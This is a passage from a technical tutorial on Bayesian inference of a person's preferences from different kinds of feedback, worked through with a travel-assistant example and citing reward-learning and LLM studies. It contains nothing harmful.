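Even then, the sum-to-one rule is a convention, so a high beta might mean that this traveller is careful, or that trips matter more to them than to other people.

Beta can also vary between signals. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) fits it separately to demonstrations, comparisons and stops, since someone may be good at judging trips and bad at planning them. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods fix one value for the overall noisiness of the feedback, and proposes adjusting beta so that less trustworthy comparisons count for less. For instance, if the assistant knows that the traveller was in a hurry when choosing the train over the coach and uses a beta of 1, that choice multiplies the odds by 1.4 instead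 of 4.

### Reading other behaviour as a choice

Most teaching signals don't look like a choice from a menu. Someone who switches off a robot has not compared two plans on a screen. Jeon and colleagues argue that the learner can treat such behaviour as a choice anyway, which they call a reward-rational choice. The designer has to specify two things: the options the person could have taken, and what each option would have led the robot to do. They call the second a grounding. The likelihood is then

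P(c | u, C) = exp(β × average utility of what c leads to) / sum over c′ in C of exp(β × average utility of what c′ leads to)

The designer fills in the options and the grounding for each signal:

| Signal | Options | What each option leads to | How the learner reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The outcomes on offer | That outcome | The chosen outcome is probably better |
| Demonstration | Every course of action open to the person | That course of action | Little else would have been much better |
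| Correction | Every change the person could have made | The robot's plan, adjusted to fit the change | No other change would have helped much more |
| Stop | Stop, or do nothing | The plan halted at that point, or the plan completed | Halting is probably better than continuing |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | Any plan that complies, all equally likely | Complying plans are good on average |
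| Praise or blame | Praise, or blame | What the robot did, or what the person had expected | Praised behaviour was probably better than expected |

Only the comparison has a list of options that both sides can see. For the other signals, the designer has to guess the options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to worse inferences. If a traveller books the coach because the train has sold out, an assistant that counts the train among the options will wrongly become more confident that the traveller is the saver.

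**Demonstrations.** A demonstration usually takes many steps, and most Bayesian work follows Ramachandran and Amir in scoring one step at a time:

P(demonstration | R) = product over steps of [ exp(β Q(s, a)) / sum over actions b of exp(β Q(s, b)) ]

Q(s, a) is the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Using Q lets the learner explain why a traveller would walk away from their destination to reach a station, since that step earns no immediate reward but leads to a good journey. The formula assumes that people may make a mistake at any step but evaluate each action as if they will make none later.

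The version in the table scores the whole course of action at once, which can give different results from scoring each step. Suppose a traveller can walk to a station with ten equally good onward trains or to another with a single train that is just as good. If each step is scored separately, the traveller is equally likely to choose either station, because the best journey from each has the same value. If whole journeys are scored, the traveller is ten times as likely to choose the first station, because ten of the eleven possible journeys go through it.

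**Corrections.** When someone pushes a robot's arm, the push changes one point of the planned movement. Jeon and colleagues map the push to a smooth path that passes through the new point and otherwise stays as close as possible to the old path. A simpler alternative treats the correction as a comparison between the old plan and the new one.

Treating a correction as a comparison can give a different update from treating it as a choice among all the available options. Suppose the assistant proposes the coach and the traveller changes it to the slower train. Treating this as a comparison with the coach multiplies the odds that the traveller is a speed-lover by 1.9. But if the traveller could have changed it to either train or left it alone, the correction is a choice from three options, and we saw above that choosing the slower train from those three leaves the odds unchanged. The results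 differ because the comparison doesn't account for the fast train, which a speed-lover would probably have chosen.

**Stops.** In the table, a stop is a choice between halting the robot and letting it complete its plan, which assumes that the person knows what the robot was about to do. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* uses a larger set of options, one for each moment when the person could have stopped the robot.

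People often stop a machine because it has already made several mistakes, which neither version describes well. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, use a hazard, the probability of a stop at this step given that none has happened yet:

hazard at step τ = 1 − exp(−λ × sum over t from 1 to τ of ρ^(τ−t) Δ(t))

Δ(t) is how much worse the action at step t was than the best one available, measured by Q under the candidate. A higher λ means a less forgiving person, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly that person forgets old mistakes. The likelihood of a stop at step τ is the hazard at τ times the probability of no stop at each earlier step.

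For example, suppose the assistant builds a journey leg by leg while the traveller watches and can stop it. Each leg is 0.2 worse than the best available for a speed-lover and 0.05 worse for a saver, with λ = 2 and ρ = 1. For the speed-lover, the hazard is 33% at the first leg and 55% at the second, so the probability of a stop at the second leg is 0.67 × 0.55, or 37%. The same probability for a saver is 16%, so a stop at the second leg multiplies the odds of a speed-lover by about 2.3. Silence through both legs is evidence for a saver, who lets them pass 74% of the time, compared with 30% for a speed-lover.

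If every action so far was the best one available under a candidate utility function, the hazard formula gives a hazard of exactly zero under that candidate. If that candidate is the true utility function, a traveller who presses the stop button by accident would permanently rule it out. Adding a small constant chance of a stop at every step would prevent this.

Some signals fit Jeon and colleagues' formula poorly, and they acknowledge that they had to modify earlier methods to include some of them. One is the state of a room when a robot first enters it. An untrodden carpet, for example, suggests that people have avoided walking on it. The original method for learning from such evidence adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have produced the room's state. Their formula instead averages the utility of those pasts and then takes the exponential, which gives a different answer.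 They also had to modify the method for stops, because earlier work had modelled only a single decision to let a robot act or not. In my reading of the formula's terms, praise and blame fit least well, because the learner rarely observes what the person had expected, and because praise and blame are the only two options, with none for a person who gives no feedback.

The assumption that the traveller chooses feedback based on the utility of the resulting outcome doesn't hold for ratings at all. Giving a trip three stars doesn't lead the assistant to do anything in particular, so there is no outcome to evaluate.

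### Ratings

The simplest likelihood for a numeric rating treats it as the true utility plus random error. If the error has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, then

P(rating y of outcome x | u) is proportional to exp(−[y − u(x)]² / 2σ²)

If the traveller rates the train 0.7 and σ is 0.2, the rating is close to the speed-lover's utility of 0.76 and far from the saver's 0.34, so the likelihood ratio is about 4.8 in favour of the speed-lover. Unlike a choice, a numeric rating carries information about the scale of utility, provided the traveller rates on the same scale as the utility function, which people who never give full marks do not.

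Baur and colleagues avoid it by using only the order of the ratings. In their model, a person has a noisy impression of an outcome's utility and reports which of several bands it falls into. The boundaries between the bands are called cutpoints:

P(rating k | u) = F(c_k − u(x)) − F(c_(k−1) − u(x)), where F(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The lowest cutpoint is minus infinity and the highest is plus infinity. The bands can have different widths, so four stars may cover a wider range of utilities than three stars. On a three-star scale with cutpoints at 4 and 6, and with the trips' utilities multiplied by ten, a speed-lover gives the train three stars 83% of the time and a saver 7% of the time. The learner also has to know or estimate each person's cutpoints, because three stars from a generous rater mean less than three from a strict one.

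### Praise, blame and silence

People training an agent often say "good", "bad" or nothing. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, by Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, models all three responses. In this model, the trainer first judges whether the agent's action was correct, and errs with probability ε. The trainer then stays silent with probability μ₊ if the action seemed correct, and μ₋ if it seemed incorrect.

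| Response | Likelihood if the action was correct | Likelihood if it was incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₊) | ε(1 − μ₊) |
| Blame | ε(1 − μ₋) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₋) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ | εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ |

To apply this to utility functions, the learner can count an action as correct under a candidate if that candidate ranks it highest.

With an error rate of 10%, praise multiplies the odds that the action was correct by nine, however often the trainer stays silent. The meaning of silence depends on when the trainer tends to give no feedback. If a trainer stays silent after 10% of the actions that seem correct and 90% of those that seem incorrect, silence has probability 0.18 after a correct action and 0.82 after an incorrect one, so it is fairly strong evidence of a mistake. If the trainer is silent equally often in both cases, silence carries no information about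 whether the action was correct.

Trainers differ in this way. A later article, *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), classified 227 training sessions. In 125, the trainer mostly praised correct actions and ignored incorrect ones. In 93 the trainer usually responded to both, in 6 the trainer mostly punished, and in 3 the trainer rarely responded.

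The sessions came from online studies in which people taught an animated dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. In the first study, an algorithm using these likelihoods learned the task perfectly in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that treated feedback as numbers to average or add up. The likelihood-based algorithm assumed that trainers were equally likely to give no feedback after correct and incorrect actions. The second study recruited only from dog-training forums, whose members more often relied on praise. A version that averaged over possible values of μ₊ and μ₋ learned the task perfectly in 50% of these sessions, compared with 23% for the original. Both versions looked for the single most likely behaviour, so the studies support the likelihoods but did not test a full posterior.

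### Plain language

A sentence can tell the assistant what to do ("take the train") or what the traveller cares about ("I hate long journeys"). In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues call the first an instruction and the second a description. An assistant that takes a description literally removes every candidate utility function that conflicts with it.

They go further by modelling why a speaker would pick one sentence over another. The speaker chooses an utterance with probability proportional to exp(β × usefulness), where

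usefulness = (1/H) × benefit now + (1 − 1/H) × average benefit in future situations

H is the number of decisions the listener will make after hearing the utterance. If the assistant will book one trip, H is 1 and only the present benefit counts. If it will book ten, future decisions get 90% of the weight. In the paper's simulations, instructions were best for a listener with one decision to make. Descriptions did better when the listener had more decisions ahead, because they apply to new situations.

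Bayes' rule then lets the listener learn from what the speaker left unsaid. Someone who says "I ate some of the cookies" probably didn't eat them all, because "all" would have been more informative. If a traveller could mention only one thing and mentioned speed, legroom probably matters less. The listener can also be wrong about H. A traveller thinking about next year's trips may describe something irrelevant to today's trip. Sumers and colleagues handle this by inferring H together with the reward function. In an experiment with human speakers, their listener recovered the speakers' reward functions.

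These formulas assume that the learner already knows which plans or features the words refer to. Jeon and colleagues see working that out as a key difficulty of learning from language.

### Combining different signals

A learner that has a likelihood for each signal can combine them by multiplication, as it did with repeated picks:

P(choice, rating, silence, … | u) = P(choice | u) × P(rating | u) × P(silence | u) × …

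The odds that the traveller is a speed-lover rise by a factor of 4 if they pick the train over the coach, and by a factor of 12 if they give the train three stars. Together, the two signals take even odds to 48 to 1, or a probability of about 98%. Multiplying the factors assumes that the signals are independent given the utility function, which is doubtful if the traveller rates the train highly just to justify having picked it.

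Many earlier systems instead add up a separate error score for each kind of feedback, with weights that a designer sets by hand. Baur and colleagues point out that explicit likelihoods make those weights unnecessary. An unreliable signal has similar probabilities under every candidate, so it has little effect on the posterior. The designer still has to choose or estimate beta, σ and the cutpoints, which determine how much each signal counts. But unlike hand-set weights, these parameters describe the teacher, so data can contradict them.

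The kind of feedback a person chooses can itself be a signal. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have corrected it or told it what to do. Jeon and colleagues suggest treating the selection of a feedback type as a further choice with its own beta.

### Teachers who choose signals in order to teach

Most of these likelihoods treat a signal as a by-product of the person's preferences. But people who know that someone is learning from them may act differently. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish a literal teacher, who simply pursues the objective, from a pedagogic one, who chooses signals for what a learner would conclude from them. In simplified notation, with even priors,

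literal: P_lit(d | u) is proportional to exp(β u(d))
pedagogic: P_ped(d | u) is proportional to P_learner(u | d)^α

Here d is a demonstration, and P_learner(u | d) is the posterior of a learner who assumes the teacher is literal. The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favours informative demonstrations.

In their example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and watches a person walk to learn whether grass is allowed too. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes either route half the time. If it is forbidden, the person always takes the pavement. Suppose the robot starts with even odds, assumes the person is literal, and sees them take the pavement. It then assigns a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 67%, to grass being forbidden.

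A pedagogic person works out what that learner would think. Walking on the grass would make the learner certain that grass is allowed, while walking on the pavement would leave it believing there is a 33% chance that grass is allowed. With α = 1, a pedagogic person who knows that grass is allowed walks on it 75% of the time. A learner that expects this treats walking on the pavement as stronger evidence that grass is forbidden, and gives that conclusion a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80%. With α = 2, the probability is 91%. This stronger conclusion is a mistake if the person was just walking home. Milli and Dragan prove that taking a pedagogic person literally does less harm than treating a literal person as pedagogic.

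People change their behaviour when they teach. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues had 60 people move through a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal themselves, and others for how well a partner did after watching them. On trials where the route could reveal the goal early, those showing a partner took the more revealing route 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for the others.

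In a second experiment with another 60 people, each of three tile colours could be safe or carry a two-point penalty. People who were showing the task went out of their way to step on safe colours, and sometimes looped back over them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those just doing the task. The researchers gave the paths to a standard algorithm that assumes a literal teacher, and it learned the rewards more accurately from the paths of people showing the task than from those of people doing it. A learner can therefore benefit from good teaching without modelling it.

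Rewards and punishments also seem to work as messages. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, compares two kinds of learner. One tries to collect as much reward as possible, and the other uses each reward as evidence about which behaviour the teacher wants, much as in the model of praise and blame above. In its example, an owner gives a dog a biscuit for each step along the path to the house. A dog that treats the biscuits as messages learns to walk to the house, while one that wants as many biscuits as possible learns to walk back and forth along the path and never go in.

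A teacher who expected the second kind of dog would avoid rewarding such loops, or would punish backward steps enough to cancel the gain. Across three sets of experiments, some with learners that responded to the feedback, people strongly tended to use rewards as messages. A learner that adds up praise as if it were utility is therefore likely to misinterpret its teacher's feedback.

Teachers may also answer questions strategically. If the assistant asks "Did you like the coach?", a traveller might say yes because they expect the assistant to suggest a slower train next, which they would like better. Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, model this by making an answer's probability rise exponentially with the value of what the learner will do after hearing it. In their simplest case, a learner has two unrelated options and the teacher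 always gives the answer that steers it towards the better one. A learner that knows this can identify the better option from one answer, while a learner that takes answers at face value has to try both options several times. Since real teachers vary, they also use a mixture:

P(answer | u) = (1 − m) × P_literal(answer | u) + m × P_planning(answer | u)

The learner infers m, the weight on planning, along with the utility function.

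*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a teacher could achieve if it knew the true feature weights and never made a mistake. Each signal from such a teacher rules out every set of weights that ranks a rejected course of action above the preferred one. With five signals of one kind, demonstrations narrowed the possibilities most, because each demonstrated course of action is better than many alternatives at once. With unlimited signals, comparisons narrowed them most, because they can rank any two courses of action, including ones that no good demonstrator would take.

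They also prove that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the weights uncertain. For example, if every trip has the same legroom, the traveller's feedback can't show how much legroom matters to them. Their algorithm therefore picks the environments first, each time adding the one that would rule out the most remaining possibilities. It then picks signals within those environments in the same way.

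They tested it on two sets of 50 simulated grid worlds, holding back ten worlds in each set. The learned rewards led to optimal behaviour in all the held-back worlds in one set and nearly optimal behaviour in the other. The same number of randomly chosen signals led to larger losses in both sets. In the second set, which contained lava, random stops taught more than random comparisons, because the teacher stopped the agent just before it entered the lava, while two random paths rarely differed in whether they touched it. A human teacher does not know their own weights as exact numbers, so these results are best read as an upper limit on how much good teaching could help.

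## Updating over a finite list of candidates

Once the learner has a list of candidates, a prior and a likelihood for the signal, it can compute the posterior exactly by simple arithmetic:

1. List the candidates, one to a row.
2. Write each candidate's prior probability next to it.
3. In the next column, write the signal's likelihood under that candidate.
4. Multiply the prior by the likelihood in each row.
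5. Add up the products. The total is the evidence.
6. Divide each product by the evidence to get the posterior.

For the next signal, the posterior column becomes the prior column, and the learner repeats steps 3 to 6. The likelihood column does not have to sum to one, because each row describes a different possible traveller.

Suppose the travel assistant considers three candidates, each with a prior of one third: a saver (w = 0.2), someone who weighs speed and cheapness equally (w = 0.5) and a speed-lover (w = 0.8). To keep the numbers simple, trips now have scores from 0 to 5, written (speed, cheapness), and beta is 1. This gives the same choice probabilities as a beta of 5 with the old scores from 0 to 1.

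The traveller first prefers (3, 0) to (0, 3). These trips are worth 2.4 and 0.6 to a speed-lover, so the Bradley–Terry likelihood is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.8)) = 0.858. The traveller then prefers (0, 4) to (2, 0).

| w | Prior | Likelihood, answer 1 | Product | Posterior | Likelihood, answer 2 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.142 | 0.047 | 0.095 | 0.943 | 0.089 | 0.175 |
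| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.731 | 0.244 | 0.478 |
| 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.858 | 0.286 | 0.572 | 0.310 | 0.177 | 0.348 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.500 | 1 | | 0.510 | 1 |

A candidate's probability rises when its likelihood is higher than the evidence and falls when it is lower. After the first answer, the speed-lover's probability rises and the saver's falls. The middle candidate's probability doesn't change, because its likelihood of 0.500 equals the evidence.

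The second answer favours the saver over the speed-lover by about 3 to 1, but the first favoured the speed-lover by about 6 to 1, so the speed-lover is still about twice as likely as the saver. The middle candidate now has the highest posterior, although it was not the best explanation of either answer, because it gives the pair of answers a probability of 0.500 × 0.731 = 0.366, compared with 0.266 for the speed-lover and 0.134 for the saver. If the answers had come in the opposite order, the posterior after one answer would have been 0.475, 0.369 and 0.156, but the final column would be the same. The evidence figures, 0.500 and 0.510, also help in comparing whole models of the teacher, as a later section explains.

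### Working in logarithms

With long runs of feedback, programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities:

log P(u | s₁, …, sₙ) = log P(u) + log P(s₁ | u) + … + log P(sₙ | u) − log P(s₁, …, sₙ)

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, update this way from demonstrations. For each candidate, their program adds the log-probabilities of the teacher's actions to the candidate's log-probability.

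The reason is that computers round very small numbers to zero. Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, give the smallest positive number in standard 64-bit arithmetic as 4.94 × 10⁻³²⁴. If a candidate gives every answer a probability of one half, the product of those probabilities falls below that number after 1,075 answers. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in machine learning, the product becomes too small after only 25 answers. If every candidate's product rounds to zero, the evidence is also zero, and step 6 divides zero by zero.

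Dividing by the evidence after each signal prevents some underflow, but a very small candidate probability can still round to zero, and no later signal can then raise it. A single long demonstration can also have a likelihood too small to store. Its logarithm can still be stored, since even the smallest positive 64-bit floating-point number has a natural logarithm of about −744.

To recover probabilities, the program subtracts the largest logarithm from each logarithm, takes exponentials, and divides each result by their sum. In the travel example, the logarithms of prior times likelihood are −3.111, −2.105 and −2.423. Subtracting −2.105 gives −1.006, 0 and −0.318, whose exponentials are 0.366, 1 and 0.728. Dividing these by their sum, 2.094, gives the final column of the table. The method also works when two candidates have logarithms of −5,000 and −5,003, which give probabilities of 95%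 and 5%.

After the subtraction, every exponential lies between 0 and 1 and the largest is exactly 1, so any that round to zero are too small to matter. Blanchard and colleagues show that this method is about as accurate as the direct calculation when the direct calculation works. They also find that dividing by the sum at the end is typically more accurate than a common shortcut, which subtracts the log of the sum and then takes the exponential.

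### A teacher who never errs

As beta grows, each likelihood approaches 1 if the candidate prefers the chosen option, 0 if it prefers the rejected one, and one half if it is indifferent. Updating then mostly rules out candidates. In the travel example, the first answer rules out the saver and leaves the middle candidate with a probability of one third and the speed-lover with two thirds. The second answer rules out the speed-lover, who would prefer (2, 0), so the assistant becomes certain that w = 0.5.

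If the traveller is a speed-lover whose second answer was a mistake, the assistant has permanently ruled out the correct candidate. At a beta of 1, a speed-lover gives that answer 31% of the time. If the traveller later prefers (3, 0) to (0, 4), as a speed-lover usually would, the one remaining candidate gives this answer a probability of zero. The evidence is then zero, so Bayes' rule gives no posterior.

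Even a careful teacher who errs on 5% of answers has a 64% chance of making at least one error in 20 answers. If the learner accounts for this error rate, an answer that distinguishes between two candidates multiplies the odds by 19 in favor of the one it fits, so one correct answer about the same pair cancels one error.

### Teaching the update to language models

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for the five-round flight task described earlier and trained language models to imitate it. The assistant updates by striking out candidates. It starts with equal probabilities on 624 of the task's 625 candidates, leaving out the user who is indifferent to everything. The simulated users always pick their best flight, so striking out is the correct update. To recommend a flight, the assistant averages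 each weight over the posterior and picks the best flight under those averages.

Some of the 624 candidates represent the same preferences. Qiu and colleagues point out that a user whose weights are all −1 always agrees with one whose weights are all −0.5. There are 80 such pairs, so a uniform prior over the list gives each of those 80 sets of preferences twice the probability of any other.

After each round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights. It picked the user's favourite 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing. Eight language models, all much weaker than today's, scored between 37% and 58% after five rounds, and most had hardly improved since the first. People given the same job scored 47%. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) reports that untrained models often fall back on simple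 rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, picked the right flight only 38% of the time even when the researchers gave it the exact assistant's posterior in words, so poor updating was not the only problem.

The researchers then trained three small models on 6,240 five-round conversations in two ways. Under "oracle teaching", the assistant in the conversations always recommended the flight the user wanted. Under "Bayesian teaching", it recommended the exact assistant's best guess, which was often wrong in early rounds. They also tested the trained models on hotel recommendations and on shopping for real products, which were not in the training data. Gemma's accuracy after five rounds was:

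| Task | Untrained | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The other two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, showed the same ordering on all three tasks. The shopping result matters most in practice, because the candidates for a shopper's wishes are hard to list. Training Gemma directly on shopping data did better still, at 84%.

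A model learns more from a teacher's guesses than from the right answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that this is because the guesses show the model how to act on incomplete evidence. To check whether wrong answers help just by preventing overfitting, they trained Gemma on correct answers with 40% replaced by random wrong ones. It reached only 45% accuracy, so the teacher's guesses helped because they were based on evidence.

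Real people were harder to predict than simulated users. The researchers asked 500 people to state their preferences and then choose flights, and the choices matched the stated preferences only 60% of the time. On these choices, the models that had learned from the exact assistant did better than the exact assistant. In simulations, Gemma also did better than the exact assistant when 10% to 60% of choices were wrong. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that language models are more robust to noise than symbolic programs. But the comparison is unfair to Bayesian updating, because the exact assistant was built on the assumption that users never err. One inconsistent choice could therefore make it rule out a user's real preferences, which a likelihood that allows for mistakes would prevent.

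In a follow-up, Tsvilodub and colleagues examined how the trained Gemma models reach their answers. The model trained with Bayesian teaching agreed with the exact assistant on 84% of recommendations, and the model trained with oracle teaching on 69%. The researchers then estimated each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity and calculated the recommendations those beliefs implied. These recommendations agreed with the exact assistant 86% of the time for the Bayesian-taught model and 78% for the oracle-taught model, so the oracle-taught model contained information about the user that its own recommendations did not fully reflect.

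They also tested whether the first model updates round by round or combines all the evidence at once, by blocking the information flow each method needs. Agreement fell to 56% when the model could only update round by round, and to 68% when it could only combine everything at once. The model's method seems closer to the second, but it probably isn't a pure form of either, since both restrictions lowered agreement.

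### Longer lists

Exact updating needs one likelihood per candidate for each signal, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of candidates. Ten features with five possible weights each give 9.8 million candidates, which would take about ten seconds per signal at a million likelihoods a second. Demonstrations take more computation, because the learner must work out how a person with each utility function would plan.

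Each additional unknown multiplies the number of candidates. If the travel assistant is also unsure which of four values beta has, its list grows from three candidates to 12, one for each pair of w and beta. The probability that w = 0.8 is then the sum of the probabilities of the four candidates with that weight. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) similarly lists every combination of a goal and a starting state. Its update is exact because the environment is deterministic.

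A row can also include a simulation of the teacher. Giles and Chan study teachers who are still learning a task, so for each candidate their program simulates how such a teacher would improve with practice. In one test, a teacher with fixed habits would behave the same way under all four candidates, so its demonstrations left each candidate's probability at 25%. With a teacher who was still learning, 500 demonstrations at a beta of 5 identified the right candidate almost with certainty, because how the teacher's behaviour changed depended on what it wanted. But the simulation has to be roughly right. In another test, with 25 candidates, the program incorrectly modelled a learning teacher as having fixed habits. After 181 demonstrations, the true candidate's probability was barely above its initial 4%.

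**Pruning.** A learner can save work by deleting candidates whose probability falls below a threshold. With a 10% threshold, the travel assistant would delete the saver after the first answer. The second answer would then give the middle candidate 58% and the speed-lover 42%. The odds between these two are the same as in the table, but the saver stays at zero when it should have risen to 17.5%. Pruning therefore causes the same kind of permanent error as assuming a perfect teacher, although a very low threshold makes it rare.

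**Resampling.** A particle filter keeps a fixed number of weighted guesses, called particles. It resamples by drawing a new set at random from the old one, in proportion to the weights, so high-weight candidates tend to be copied and low-weight ones tend to disappear. Unlike pruning, this keeps each candidate's probability correct on average. The saver would have a 37% chance of disappearing after the first answer with ten particles, and about a 1 in 20,000 chance with 100.

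*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) used a particle filter to infer goals from a known set, with each particle holding a goal and a guess at the person's current plan. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) added new candidates during inference. Its program infers which word someone is spelling as they stack lettered blocks. Exact updating would have to consider between 145 and 807 words, depending on the blocks. The program instead proposes words that would complete the letters already stacked, calculates how well each explains all the moves so far, resamples, and merges duplicates by adding their weights.

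For example, if someone puts *i* on *n*, the program may propose "pink". If they then put *t* on *p*, a poor move for spelling "pink", that word loses most of its weight and probably disappears. It can still return if the program proposes it again, because the program weighs new proposals against all the moves so far. In 16 test scenarios, the method was about as accurate as exact updating with a fraction of the computation. But with few particles, the program could stick with a misleading early guess, much as human participants did.

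### Goals that nobody can list

When people state their goals in ordinary language, the designer cannot list the candidates beforehand. Two recent systems have a language model list them during the conversation. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) have the model propose a small set of possible intentions, drop some as the conversation continues, and score how well each fits what the user has said. They use this score in place of the log-likelihood. They avoid the probability the model assigns to the user's exact words because typos and message length affect it.

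*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that allows the goals themselves to change, as when someone planning a cake later adds that it must contain no dairy. The system asks a language model which of two sets of goals is more likely, repeats this for many pairs, and keeps the sets that win most often. A win rate is not a posterior probability, since two compatible sets can both win 80% of their comparisons. The researchers do not claim that the method is optimal, but users can easily read and correct the resulting list.

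*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list with a neural network's predictions. Its assistant helps a player build a house in a version of Minecraft but cannot see the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier work had used about ten goals or fewer. The network takes the history of play and predicts the probability of each of ten block types at each of the 1,100 positions in the grid, so the assistant needs 11,000 probabilities instead of one per house.

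The network learns to estimate the posterior from simulated games in which the true plan is known, without multiplying a prior by a likelihood. Training penalises it for giving the correct blocks a low probability, and with enough data, the best way to reduce that penalty is to predict the posterior probabilities. The houses in the training set act as the prior, and the simulated player's behaviour supplies the likelihood. Predicting each position separately loses some information, because separate predictions cannot represent that a wall will be either all wood or all stone. The network can still correct its predictions for the whole wall once the player places one block.

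The simulated player has to resemble real people. Laidlaw and colleagues found that players trained only for efficient building were bad at predicting human actions and built much faster than people. The researchers chose a player that combines planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people. On houses it had not seen in training, the assistant working with this simulated player built 26% of each house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built only about 3%.

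An earlier comparison, with a simpler simulated player, tested a standard reinforcement learning method that did not predict the plan separately. The best version of this method built 7% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 27%. AssistanceZero also searched over future moves during training, so predicting the plan may not explain the whole difference.

In a study, real players needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When they broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it often removed the rest.

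## Updating over a continuous range of candidates

A list of three weights leaves out a traveller whose w is 0.65. To include all travellers, the assistant can let w be any number from 0 to 1. There are then too many candidates to give each a positive probability, so the assistant assigns probabilities to ranges of w instead. It uses a density, a curve p(w) where the area under the curve between two values is the probability that w lies between them. Over a narrow range, that area is roughly the curve's height times the range's width. The height is not a probability and can be greater than 1.

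Any single value of w now has probability zero, because the area under the density curve at a single point is zero. This does not rule the value out, as a zero on the list did, because the density around it can still rise as feedback arrives. Only a range where the density is zero stays excluded permanently.

Bayes' rule keeps its form, with an integral in place of the sum:

p(w | s) = P(s | w) × p(w) / ∫ P(s | v) × p(v) dv

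The likelihood P(s | w) is still an ordinary probability, because the teacher's answer is still one of a few possibilities.

### The two answers again

Suppose the prior is uniform, so p(w) = 1 from 0 to 1. The traveller again prefers the trip (3, 0) to (0, 3). Those trips differ in utility by 3w − 3(1 − w) = 6w − 3, so the likelihood is logistic(6w − 3), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). This curve rises from 0.05 at w = 0 to 0.95 at w = 1, and its average height is 0.5. Dividing by that average gives the posterior density:

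p(w | answer 1) = 2 × logistic(6w − 3)

At w = 0.8 the density is 1.72, so the probability that w lies between 0.75 and 0.85 is about 1.72 × 0.1, or 17%.

The traveller then prefers (0, 4) to (2, 0), which has likelihood logistic(4 − 6w). The new density is proportional to logistic(6w − 3) × logistic(4 − 6w), a hump with its peak at w = 0.58. The results differ somewhat from those for the three-candidate list:

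| | Before any answer | After answer 1 | After answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of w, any number allowed | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Mean of w, three candidates | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Standard deviation, any number allowed | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Standard deviation, three candidates | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Chance that w is above 0.5, any number allowed | 50% | 79% | 61% |
| Chance that w is above 0.5, three candidates | 33% | 57% | 35% |

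The first answer moves the mean further in the continuous version because the list has no candidate above 0.8. The second answer conflicts with the first, so it moves the mean back without narrowing the spread. The two versions differ most in the last two rows. The list ends with 48% of its probability on w = 0.5, where speed and cheapness count equally, while the continuous version gives that exact value no probability and divides all of it between the values above and below.

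The final density has heights of 0.57, 1.56 and 1.13 at the three listed weights. Dividing each height by their sum gives 0.175, 0.478 and 0.348, the list's final probabilities. The list was therefore a correct but very coarse sample of the curve.

### Working on a grid

A program can approximate the curve with a finer list of candidates. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal cells, takes the middle of each cell as a candidate, and follows the six steps from the previous section. Even ten cells, centred on 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, give a mean of 0.557 after the two answers, which matches the exact mean to three decimals.

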